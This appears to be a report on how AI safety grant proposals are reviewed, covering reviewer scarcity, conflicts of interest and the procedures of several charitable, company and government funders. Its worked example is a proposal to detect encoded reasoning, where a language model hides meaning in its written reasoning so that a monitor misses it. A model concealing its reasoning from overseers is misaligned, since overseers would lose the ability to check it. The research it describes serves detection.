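# Expert review of AI safety grant proposals in a small research field

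## What expert review of a grant proposal is, and why the field's size matters

In expert review of a grant proposal, a funder asks people who understand the area of research whether the planned project deserves money. Governments, charities and companies all use it to divide up research funds. *Peer review for science funding* (Tartari and Kolympiris, 2022) reports that in 2015 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, asked 16,255 scientists to judge 51,588 proposals. Funders of AI safety research have far fewer people to ask, and those people are often the applicants' colleagues, rivals or friends.

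AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is a branch of this field. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its goal as building AI that does what people mean it to do, without harmful side effects and with people still able to oversee it. Much of the work is experimental. In these experiments, a researcher gets an existing language model to misbehave, then checks whether a given technique detects or prevents the misbehaviour. Other projects are mathematical, or borrow from economics and cognitive science.

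A proposal is a written request for money to carry out a stated piece of research. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), first-stage applicants write up to 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it, up to 500 on what they will deliver and when, and up to 200 justifying the budget. They also name their collaborators and list the team's five most relevant earlier outputs. Other information an expert might want, such as whether the team works well together or whether someone has already tried the method and given up without reporting it, usually has to come from outside the proposal.

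### How a proposal passes through a funder

Suppose two researchers at a small nonprofit and a third at a university want $400,000 for eighteen months of work on encoded reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of trouble. But a model might write reasoning whose real meaning goes beyond the ordinary sense of the words, so that a reader misses what matters. The team plans to train models under conditions that might encourage this and to build a detector for it. Encoded reasoning was one of 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety work, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

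The team first submits an expression of interest, a summary of perhaps 300 words, to be screened by a grantmaker. Grantmakers, also called program officers, work for a funder, investigating proposals and recommending grants. By a rough estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. During screening, the grantmaker checks that the team is eligible and that the project fits what the funder wants to support. This stage can eliminate most applications. In the first round of AISI's programme, 101 of more than 800 advanced to a full application.

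A team that passes screening sends a longer research plan with a timeline and a budget, and may have a video call with the grantmaker. The funder then needs expert opinion on the proposal. From here on, "reviewer" means anyone whose judgement of a proposal's merit informs the funding decision, including the grantmaker. If the grantmaker knows little about encoded reasoning, the funder can consult a technical advisor, a researcher outside its grantmaking staff who advises it on scientific questions. The advisor might say whether the planned detector could tell a hidden message from sloppy writing.

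Public funders more often collect written reviews from several outside experts and then convene a panel of reviewers, who score the proposals and agree on a ranking or recommendation. Tartari and Kolympiris describe this sequence as the usual one in science funding. Charitable funders can be less formal. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes grantmakers who seek out people who have worked closely with an applicant, and neutral experts who can judge the applicant's output.

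Often someone else makes the final decision. At a charitable funder, the grantmaker typically writes a recommendation and a senior colleague or the donor approves it. Government chains can be longer. Shailes (2017), in *Peer Review*, surveyed large science funders and found that at the NSF a division director signs off on the program officer's recommendation, while at the Australian Research Council a government minister makes the final choice. Whoever decides on the encoded-reasoning project may never have read a paper on the subject, and so depends on others to report the experts' views accurately.

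Afterwards, the NSF routinely sends applicants the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest. AISI continues to evaluate teams after they win a grant. It pays each team monthly in arrears as the team reports on its milestones, and AISI staff assess a final report against what the team promised.

### How it differs from journal review and from finding new projects

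Most scientists know peer review from journals, where reviewers judge a finished paper and can look for mistakes in its data. Grant reviewers have to predict how research will turn out. Tartari and Kolympiris think this difference is large enough that findings about journal review are hard to apply to grant review. The encoded-reasoning detector, for example, doesn't exist yet, so reviewers have to guess whether it will work, whether these three people can build it in eighteen months, whether $400,000 is a reasonable budget, and whether the results would make anyone safer. AISI's criteria also combine these kinds of questions, covering the research's relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, as well as whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver.

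Errors are also harder to discover in grant review than in journal review. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal, but a team whose proposal is rejected may never do the work, in which case the funder never learns what it turned down.

Unlike papers, proposals also compete for money, because each grant leaves less of the funding round's budget for other teams. The European Research Council funded 12% of about 7,500 applications in 2016, according to Shailes, and AISI's first round funded 60 projects, fewer than 8% of those that applied. An enthusiastic review of one proposal therefore lowers the chances of other proposals in the round, including any submitted by the reviewer's friends or rivals.

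Some AI safety funders have less rigid budgets than a government agency. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for proposals but was ready to spend substantially more if enough good applications arrived. 80,000 Hours reports that a lack of staff time often limits spending more than a lack of money does. Proposals then compete for grantmakers' limited attention.

Grantmakers evaluate proposals, but they also look for projects to fund. They publish calls for research they would like to see, persuade people to found organisations, and suggest new lines of work to groups they already fund. This report does not cover that search, which raises separate questions about strategy and about who gets asked. The two activities overlap when a funder's staff help write proposals that the funder will later judge. AISI assigns each shortlisted team a "Research Sponsor" who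 helps refine the full application, and a panel independent of the sponsors makes the final assessment.

### What makes a field small

A field can employ a fair number of people and still be small for the purposes of review. Its size for review depends on how many people understand a proposal's line of work well enough to judge its quality, and how many of them have no stake in the outcome.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time equivalents across some 70 organisations, with another 500 or so in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The author told a reader that the numbers were intuitive guesses made after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research. One commenter thought the new estimate might be low by 50 to 100%, because earlier ones had always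 needed raising later. Even doubled, the total is tiny compared with the NSF's list of reviewers. If 600 people were spread evenly over Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas, each area would have about 29. This is only an order of magnitude, since the areas overlap and some are much more popular than others. The count also includes beginners, and not everyone in it could judge a stranger's research plan.

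These researchers also tend to work with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 1,233 authors with two or more papers whose work fell purely under safety, and 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety specialist. That figure does not measure how many safety researchers know one another personally, and many of the 1,233 could be strangers. This is much less likely within a single research area of a few dozen people. The person best able to judge a proposal there may have written a paper with the applicant, be trying to hire them, or be applying for the same money.

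### Counting the reviewers who are left

Suppose that 20 people in the world understand encoded reasoning well enough to judge the invented proposal. The count below shows how many of them could do so independently under the rules on a form that the NSF gave its panelists in January 2026. Panelists must stop work on a proposal if it involves their current employer, anyone with whom they have collaborated or written a paper in the past 48 months, their PhD supervisor or a PhD student of theirs from any period, or a close friend. The count also excludes anyone with a competing proposal in the same round. Each person appears once, under the first reason that applies.

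| Who drops out | Number | Reviewers left |
|---|---|---|
| The three applicants | 3 | 17 |
| People with a competing proposal in the round | 4 | 13 |
| Colleagues at the applicants' two employers | 4 | 9 |
| Recent co-authors and collaborators | 4 | 5 |
| The lead applicant's PhD supervisor | 1 | 4 |
| A close friend of one applicant | 1 | 3 |

Three people remain, which is the minimum number of outside opinions that the NSF sought on virtually every application when Shailes wrote. Shailes also cites an Austrian study that recommended the same minimum for bioscience proposals. The subfield can therefore supply one set of reviews only if all three people are available and willing. The competing proposals need reviewers too, and the funder will probably ask the same people.

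The numbers are made up, but the effect does not depend on them. A researcher has roughly as many co-authors, colleagues and friends in a large field as in a small one. In a field of 2,000 people, excluding the three applicants and the ten people with ties to them would still remove only 13 people. If a fifth of the field had also applied for money, as in the example, nearly 1,600 possible reviewers would be left.

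Stricter rules shrink the pool further. Academic Jobs' *NSF Tightens Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Grant-Review Panels* (2026), a second-hand account that points to coverage in *Science*, reports that from August 2026 the agency bars reviewers from an entire panel if their institution has a proposal before it. If two of the last three reviewers work at institutions with competing proposals, only one can sit on the panel. The NSF already had difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and for fast-moving technologies, and AI safety fits both descriptions. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) records that the agency's chief management officer told its governing board about this difficulty in February.

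A charitable funder need not follow the NSF's list, and any funder can widen the pool by asking people from neighbouring areas. Someone who studies language models in general could say something useful about the encoded-reasoning project, but would be less likely to know that a similar detector had failed the year before. Tartari and Kolympiris cite a study of the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, in which reviewers were better informed about projects near their own area but also more biased about them. AI safety funders have published nothing comparable. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, the funder loses some knowledge along with the bias each time it applies an exclusion in the table.

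Expert review is difficult in a small field for several reasons. The same few people must review every proposal in the subfield on top of doing their own research. A funder that wants an informed opinion will sometimes have to get it from someone with a stake in the outcome, and then decide how far to discount it. Reviewers also disagree, even when they are competent and honest, and a funder with only two opinions has little way of telling which one is the outlier. When only one available expert understands the method, that person's view may settle the grant even if someone else formally makes the decision.

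The last difficulty is that reviewers may be afraid to speak frankly. A reviewer who calls the encoded-reasoning plan weak may need a job, a co-author or a favourable review from the same applicants next year. Removing the reviewer's name gives only modest protection, because an applicant who knows the subfield can work out the same three names.

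## Who reviews for charitable and company funders

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large call for AI safety proposals, following the review methods of public science agencies. It gave $7.1 million to 37 teams, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. Under the call's rules, outside experts reviewed full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists then ranked them. The winners included two people who would have been obvious choices as reviewers: Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano, who was studying how people could supervise increasingly powerful AI.

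Among the charities that fund most AI safety work today, some employ full-time grantmakers, and others rely on researchers who review for a few hours a week or join for a single round. A few give an expert a budget and let that person choose the projects.

### Salaried grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's reviewers are mainly its own grantmakers. They work full time, so they can question applicants at length and compare many proposals. But researchers who become grantmakers gradually grow less familiar with the details of experiments, and few people with a strong technical background have wanted the job.

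The shortage of grantmakers was severe before the $40 million call of 2025. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, guessed that Open Philanthropy, as it then was, had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who makes such grants there, replied without disputing the number. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two, and said technical grantmakers were hard to hire, which partly explained the lack. He also said that when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. By then he was setting up a new team and had hired several junior grantmakers, and an open call was planned for the following months.

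Open Philanthropy also consulted technical advisors before anyone applied, when it drew up its list of 21 research areas. It told applicants that the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew and was not meant as an objective ranking of importance. It starred eight areas as favourites, including encoded reasoning, the subject of the invented proposal in the previous section. It marked three with a dagger to show that proposals faced a high bar, including the design of language models whose inner workings are easier to understand and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. A team with a plan in either of these two areas was therefore at a disadvantage before a grantmaker read its proposal.

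Staff handled the applications themselves and reviewed larger requests in more depth. They expected grants to range from $50,000 to $5 million. A small grant would usually require only a written plan and a short video call, while a large one needed further discussion of the staff's main doubts. Staff aimed to answer each expression of interest within two weeks and to decide on a full proposal in about two months. After the April deadline, they warned that replies to late applicants would be slower because most staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

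A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answers to senior colleagues and, through them, to the donors. The largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The technical advisors are not accountable for grants in this way, so they can influence what the staff look for without having to defend a particular decision.

### Part-time fund managers

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on fund managers who had other jobs and typically worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the fund's niche as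 early, small and speculative projects.

*Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* is Asya Bergal's account of the fund, which she joined in June 2020 and chaired from February 2021. When she arrived, the fund had five managers and held three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. As chair, she hired more managers and began to bring in temporary guest managers. The guests added capacity, and the fund could see how they judged proposals before offering them a longer appointment.

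Managers like these could bring fresh knowledge of the field from their main jobs, but some also worked for other funders. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, as did the chair of a sister fund. *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching* reports that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets over the previous year. An applicant who approached Open Philanthropy and one of these funds separately might therefore have relied on the same person's opinion twice.

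Appointment was also fairly informal. A commenter on *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* thought it sensible that EA Funds had chosen its managers privately, but asked whether it would take public applications for guest positions.

The managers' judgement of merit was close to final. When EA Funds announced that it would join the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, it said that fund managers would keep making grant recommendations. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* says the centre's own review includes due diligence and legal compliance, but does not suggest that it includes a second scientific opinion.

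Part-time work slowed decisions. The organisation admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long, particularly where its capacity was stretched. It planned to hire full-time leadership for the fund. In August 2026 the existing managers stepped back and chose to close the fund instead of handing it over. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that donors had trusted these particular managers to use the money as intended.

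Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds to donors, took a similar view. It had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and relied on it for recommendations, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* says that this conclusion does not carry over to the successor fund, which has different managers and a slightly different remit. If a fund mostly offers the judgement of a few people, its nine-year record is weak evidence of how well their replacements will choose grants.

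The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and before that worked on AI in venture capital. At its launch the fund was recruiting a full-time associate program officer, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking and was expected to have their own views on the field. Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, is an advisor. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. The change should allow more time for each application, but at first there are only one or two reviewers, who will know some parts of the field less well than a larger group of working researchers would. Some of the former managers still review part-time, at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

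### Recommenders hired for one round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's main donors. It assembles a new group of reviewers, called Recommenders, for every round. The Recommenders each evaluate applicants and propose grant amounts.

In both 2024 and 2025 there were twelve Recommenders, with six on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. The main round of 2026 is divided in the same way, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have their own Recommenders. The organisers draw up a list of candidates with the funder and invite people from it. They warn past grantees to expect different reviewers, who may judge the same work differently.

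When the fund announces its results, it names the reviewers who agree to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nine of the twelve. They included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Others were academics, or writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter on AI. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists only six people, three of whom (Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson) served again the next year.

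These people know the field well, but no one could know every subject they have to judge. The 2025 grants went to mathematical research on AI, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, journalism, forecasting and government policy, among other things. The rules allow for this by requiring only that a Recommender skim each eligible application. In one earlier round, the group held four meetings lasting hours each, and its members read applications and spoke with applicants in between. That is a lot of time for someone with another job, but not much for judging grants on the scale of the 2025 round, in which $34.33 million was recommended.

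Tallinn decides how far to defer to each Recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The fund's formula for turning Recommenders' valuations into grants, described later in this report, does not bind him, and he may also fund something that the process as a whole did not endorse. Tracks with the same number of Recommenders can receive very different amounts of money. In 2025, the three Freedom Track Recommenders accounted for $13.99 million of recommendations and the three on the Fairness Track for $1.8 million, though the advance estimate for each track was $2 million to $4 million. Those totals depend both on what the Recommenders thought of the applications and on how much Tallinn trusted their judgement.

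Speculators, who are individuals chosen by Tallinn or an advisor to the fund, can approve a quick initial grant before the Recommenders review an application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes them as volunteers with budgets. They can remain anonymous to applicants, and none of them specialises in a particular track. An application needs one of these initial grants to be sure of consideration in the main process. A Recommender can add an application without one, but this is rare, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

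Lightcone Commons, which completed its first round in 2026, developed out of the same system but serves many funders at once. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the forum LessWrong. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that evaluators receive 2% of the money funders allocate to them, so an evaluator allocated $5 million would earn $100,000. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and they can leave at any time. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to persuade funders. This rewards being right only to the extent that funders can tell which evaluations are right, and research can take years to show results.

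### Regrantors

Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, gives experts called regrantors budgets to grant at their own discretion. In 2025 the budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. A regrantor doesn't have to convince a committee that a project has merit, so money can reach a new team quickly.

The main argument for this system is that experts know things they could not easily pass on to a funder. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Jesse Hoogland. In late 2023, Hubinger and three other regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200 to find out whether studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training could help with alignment. The team became the research organisation Timaeus and later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor might have known that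 Hubinger was an expert, but probably would not have known his opinion of Hoogland.

Richardson worked for Manifund and was describing grants he considered successes, so the example shows how regranting can work but not how often it does. He thought Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere some months later. He said he could not judge the research agenda well himself and gave weight to endorsements from other researchers. In a smaller case from his review, two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, put $9,000 towards an updated survey of AI safety research. Nanda was later less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

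Some regrantors rely less on inside knowledge. One early regrantor, with a budget of about $50,000 and a large professional network, made eight grants. Only one came from asking that network for suggestions, and one other from something he knew privately. He tended to leave proposals that depended on the merits of a research approach to funders with more expertise. A budget of this size may also be too small to attract the best suggestions, since contacts are unlikely to propose a new organisation that needs several times as much.

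Regrantors choose projects publicly. Hoogland said that other funders could easily see who was backing the team and why, which helped it raise more money. A regrantor whose choices look poor gets a bad reputation among colleagues.

### Staff screening, then outside advisors

Generalist staff at the Foresight Institute, a charity that supports work on emerging technologies, first check proposals for fit and quality. They pass the strong ones to technical advisors for further evaluation, and may then send the applicant written questions or arrange a short call.

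The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes this procedure for the call that closed on 31 October 2026. The institute expected the process to take about three months after the deadline, and typical grants were between $30,000 and $100,000. An earlier programme had the same two stages, with a target of eight weeks. The institute's *Secure AI Grant* put that programme's spending at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year.

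Screening saves the advisors' time, which matters if only a few people can judge a given method. But it also lets staff reject a proposal before any specialist has seen it, a particular risk for unusual technical ideas whose value may not be obvious to a generalist. The criteria for the 2026 call make screening harder still, because they combine the team's ability to deliver with the project's effect on existential risk and its potential for a large benefit.

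Foresight does not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback, so they cannot tell at which stage they were rejected. With their permission, the institute may share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, where a different group of evaluators can consider them.

### Who judges for companies

Company-funded programmes have published less about their reviewers. The largest joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Several charitable donors, including Tallinn, also supported it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. According to the launch announcement, an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people experienced in grantmaking would help Meridian.

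That arrangement ended in 2025. Meridian announced in June that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies, took over direct management of the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports awards of more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. It calls the review process rigorous but does not name the reviewers or say how many there were. The calls for proposals had gone out the previous year, before the change of management, so it is unclear how much of the judging took place under Meridian.

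In December 2023, OpenAI also announced its own programme, the Superalignment Fast Grants, worth $10 million, for research on controlling AI more capable than people. It promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline and did not name the judges. The company's charitable arm now gives away larger sums, but for other purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that received $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism.

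Other company grants come as computing resources. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety research on models that anyone can download.

### The funders compared

A dash in the table means that the funder's call or announcement does not give the terms.

| Funder | Kind of reviewer | Paid or volunteer | Final say |
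|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmakers, with technical advisors | Grantmakers salaried; advisors — | Senior staff or the donor |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed August 2026) | Part-time and guest fund managers | Volunteers in the early years | Fund managers, subject to legal and other checks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time grantmakers | Salaried | EA Funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Speculators, then Recommenders for one round | Speculators volunteer; Recommenders — | Jaan Tallinn |
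| Lightcone Commons | Independent evaluators | 2% of the money allocated to them | Each funder, for its own money |
| Manifund | Regrantors | — | The regrantor, within a budget |
| Foresight Institute | Staff, then technical advisors | Staff salaried; advisors — | Foresight Institute |
| AI Safety Fund | Not named | — | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | Not named | — | OpenAI |

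## Who reviews for government programmes

Government funders publish more about their review procedures than most charities and companies do, so applicants can usually tell what kind of person will judge their proposal at each stage, but not who that person will be. The most detailed example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies.

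### The Alignment Project's first round

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a public list of answers to applicants, AISI first checked that applicants were eligible and did due diligence on their organisations. The Research Sponsors then judged the quality of eligible expressions of interest.

The sponsors used five criteria. A relevant proposal addressed a well-defined problem within the programme's aims. A feasible one had a realistic plan for its time and budget, and addressed what might go wrong. An innovative one went beyond incremental improvements to existing work, and an actionable one would produce something that companies, regulators or other researchers could use. The team also needed the expertise and track record to deliver the project.

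Applications had to pass all five criteria. A careful replication of an experiment on encoded reasoning might therefore fail on innovation alone, even if the field badly needed it. This rule can reject most applications even when reviewers are fairly lenient on each criterion. If two thirds of proposals passed each one independently, only 13% would pass all five. But AISI also told applicants that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically" and would shortlist those most likely to win funding, so sponsors may have let a strong idea make up for a weaker plan.

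AISI then assigned one of the sponsors to each shortlisted team, matched by subject, to advise on the proposal's scope, methods, risks and budget. Sponsors also helped teams explain how the research would lead to safer AI. A sponsor could check the full application before the team submitted it, but could not sit on the final panel. AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. Sponsors also could not tell teams the result.

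A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board decided which to fund. When AISI announced the results, it said that expert reviewers and a moderation board had carried out this stage. Moderation boards usually compare scores across proposals and correct for harsh or lenient reviewers, but AISI did not explain how this one worked or name its members.

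| Stage | Who judged | Applications | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Research Sponsors | More than 800 | 101 | Under 13% |
| Full application | Independent panel, then selection board | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole round | | More than 800 | 60 | Under 8% |

About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage. The independent panel could correct for a sponsor's enthusiasm about a shortlisted proposal, but it could not reinstate a good proposal that the sponsors had turned down.

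The 59% success rate at the second stage also depended on how much money was available. The programme's total rose from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's contribution would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. AISI later reported awarding over £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have covered only about 33 projects, so some teams may owe their grants more to the new money than to a high score.

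### The timetable

Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, and AISI planned to give first-stage results on 17 September. The applications were short, but reading 800 of them at half an hour each would take 400 hours, a full working week for ten people. Having a second sponsor read every application would double that. Sponsors could have started reading before the deadline, but many researchers submit close to it.

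AISI allowed more time for review in a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project. AISI's *Grants* describes the same two stages and the same use of sponsors, with two to four weeks for the first stage.

Shortlisted teams in the Alignment Project had until 15 October to finish their full applications, and AISI planned to notify them of its decisions between 5 and 19 November. The process would have taken eight to ten weeks from the first deadline, about as fast as Open Philanthropy aimed to be in its 2025 call.

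The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date. The UK government timed it for the end of an international AI summit in India (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and successful teams may have heard earlier. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the reviewing ran late. AISI's announcement gave no dates for the earlier stages, so it is unclear whether the sponsors finished in a week.

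### Advisers and co-funders

The Alignment Project has an advisory board of seven:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal
- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
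- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research

Most of the advisers work mainly in neighbouring disciplines, which suits a programme meant to bring mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists into alignment. AISI says they guide the programme's direction and research focus, while the press release describes the board as leading the project. None of AISI's accounts of the procedure mentions the advisers scoring proposals, but they could still affect the results by influencing which subjects AISI seeks proposals on. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. A later section discusses such ties.

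The co-funders could influence the decision more directly. Under the AISI guidance, each member of the coalition could review and score applications by its own criteria. In the first months, members included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Applicants could prepare for AISI's five published criteria but not for a co-funder's private ones. However, a proposal that one funder found unconvincing might appeal to another with different priorities.

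Some differences between funders came from the type of applicant. Universities and nonprofits applied for grants, while companies might receive venture capital for a share of the business. An investor would reasonably care about commercial prospects, which are not among AISI's five criteria. OpenAI, which joined later, said its money did not influence the existing selection process.

### The second round

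In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round of The Alignment Project would open that summer. AISI now says on the programme's website that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason in this notice. Several of the people behind the programme left in the same year. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. He then co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, with two other members of the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project. More researchers from the team are joining them. Neither Irving nor Resolution connects these departures with the dropped round.

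Even so, they show a weakness of relying on in-house experts. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, and its alignment team could both run the programme and advise the teams that won grants. Few government funders have that much specialist knowledge on staff. But these researchers can easily find other work in the field, and a funder that loses them must find new reviewers in a small pool. Resolution may also make grants one day, and some of AISI's former staff would then be judging proposals for a different funder.

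### Panels at the National Science Foundation

The NSF relies more on outside reviewers. Its program officers, who are usually scientists, base their recommendations on written reviews, panel discussions or both.

The NSF's merit review covered AI safety directly in a programme the agency ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for ensuring the safety of systems that learn from data, with evidence from experiments, mathematical proof or both. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme, and the first awards totalled $10.9 million.

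Applicants had to list everyone involved in a project, including postdoctoral researchers, unpaid collaborators and members of any advisory committee. NSF staff used the lists when choosing reviewers. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. This kept applicants from using a funder's endorsement to impress the reviewers, but it also kept Open Philanthropy grantmakers who knew a team's earlier work well from vouching for it.

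Only US institutions could apply to the programme, and each researcher could join just one proposal per deadline. The NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four required sections. Research on defending AI systems against attackers was outside the programme's scope. Rules like these save reviewers from reading proposals that the funder could not support, and they make it harder to make exceptions to the scope for a favoured applicant.

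In December 2025, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, a memo to staff, lowered the minimum number of reviews for a full proposal from three to two. If a program officer cannot get two outside reviews, an NSF employee with enough expertise and no conflict of interest may write one of the two. The memo describes such cases as rare. The employee can be the program officer handling the proposal, who could then write one of the two reviews and also recommend the award.

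Program officers could already reject low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion. They may now also recommend awards without one if they think the individual reviews give enough support. Panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that a program officer has set aside. When a panel meets, its summary should usually be three to five sentences long and include any significant differences of opinion.

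The NSF gave practical reasons for the changes. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals, and the agency had fewer staff to deal with it. Cobb reports that in February 2026 the agency had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier. The NSF also acknowledged in the memo that demands on outside reviewers are growing and that finding three for some proposals can take too long.

According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a bulletin from a federation of biology societies, one NSF directorate still requires two outside reviews but uses panel discussions for proposals with variable scores. The aim is to save panel time for the cases that need it most, which seems sensible if two favourable reviews are good evidence of merit. They are weaker evidence in a small subfield, where both reviewers may have trained in the same group or share the same assumptions.

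For the encoded-reasoning proposal in the first section, only three independent experts remained. Under the old minimum, the NSF would have needed reviews from all three or a written justification for an exception. It can now proceed if one declines, and perhaps if two do. The proposal gets a decision sooner, but one reviewer's mistake is more likely to affect the outcome.

### Programme directors at ARIA

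The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research, gives far more responsibility to one person. A programme director designs a research programme, takes advice on proposals and decides which to support. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made this approach well known.

ARIA's main AI safety programme is Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. Other teams study how to fit such systems into society. It would be hard to assemble a panel whose members all understood this combination. A director who chose the combination can more easily see where a proposal fits, and can back an idea that a panel would find too strange. But the director judges proposals against their own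 plan, so a researcher who thinks the plan is mistaken has little chance of support from that programme.

A director can also use applications to improve the design of the programme. In a later call for an organisation to carry out a whole research agenda, ARIA asked applicants whether they had concerns about it sharing their general ideas on governance with other applicants, to help it find the best structure for the organisation. A panel that ranks competing proposals would normally keep them confidential.

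### What public rules add and what they cost

Published criteria let a rejected applicant see what the funder was supposed to consider, but they are much less useful if the applicant never learns how reviewers applied them. AISI told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals for a future round, but it did not give them individual feedback, and its published procedure had no route for appeal. The NSF sends applicants their reviews, which protects them better because they can at least see whether a reviewer misunderstood the method.

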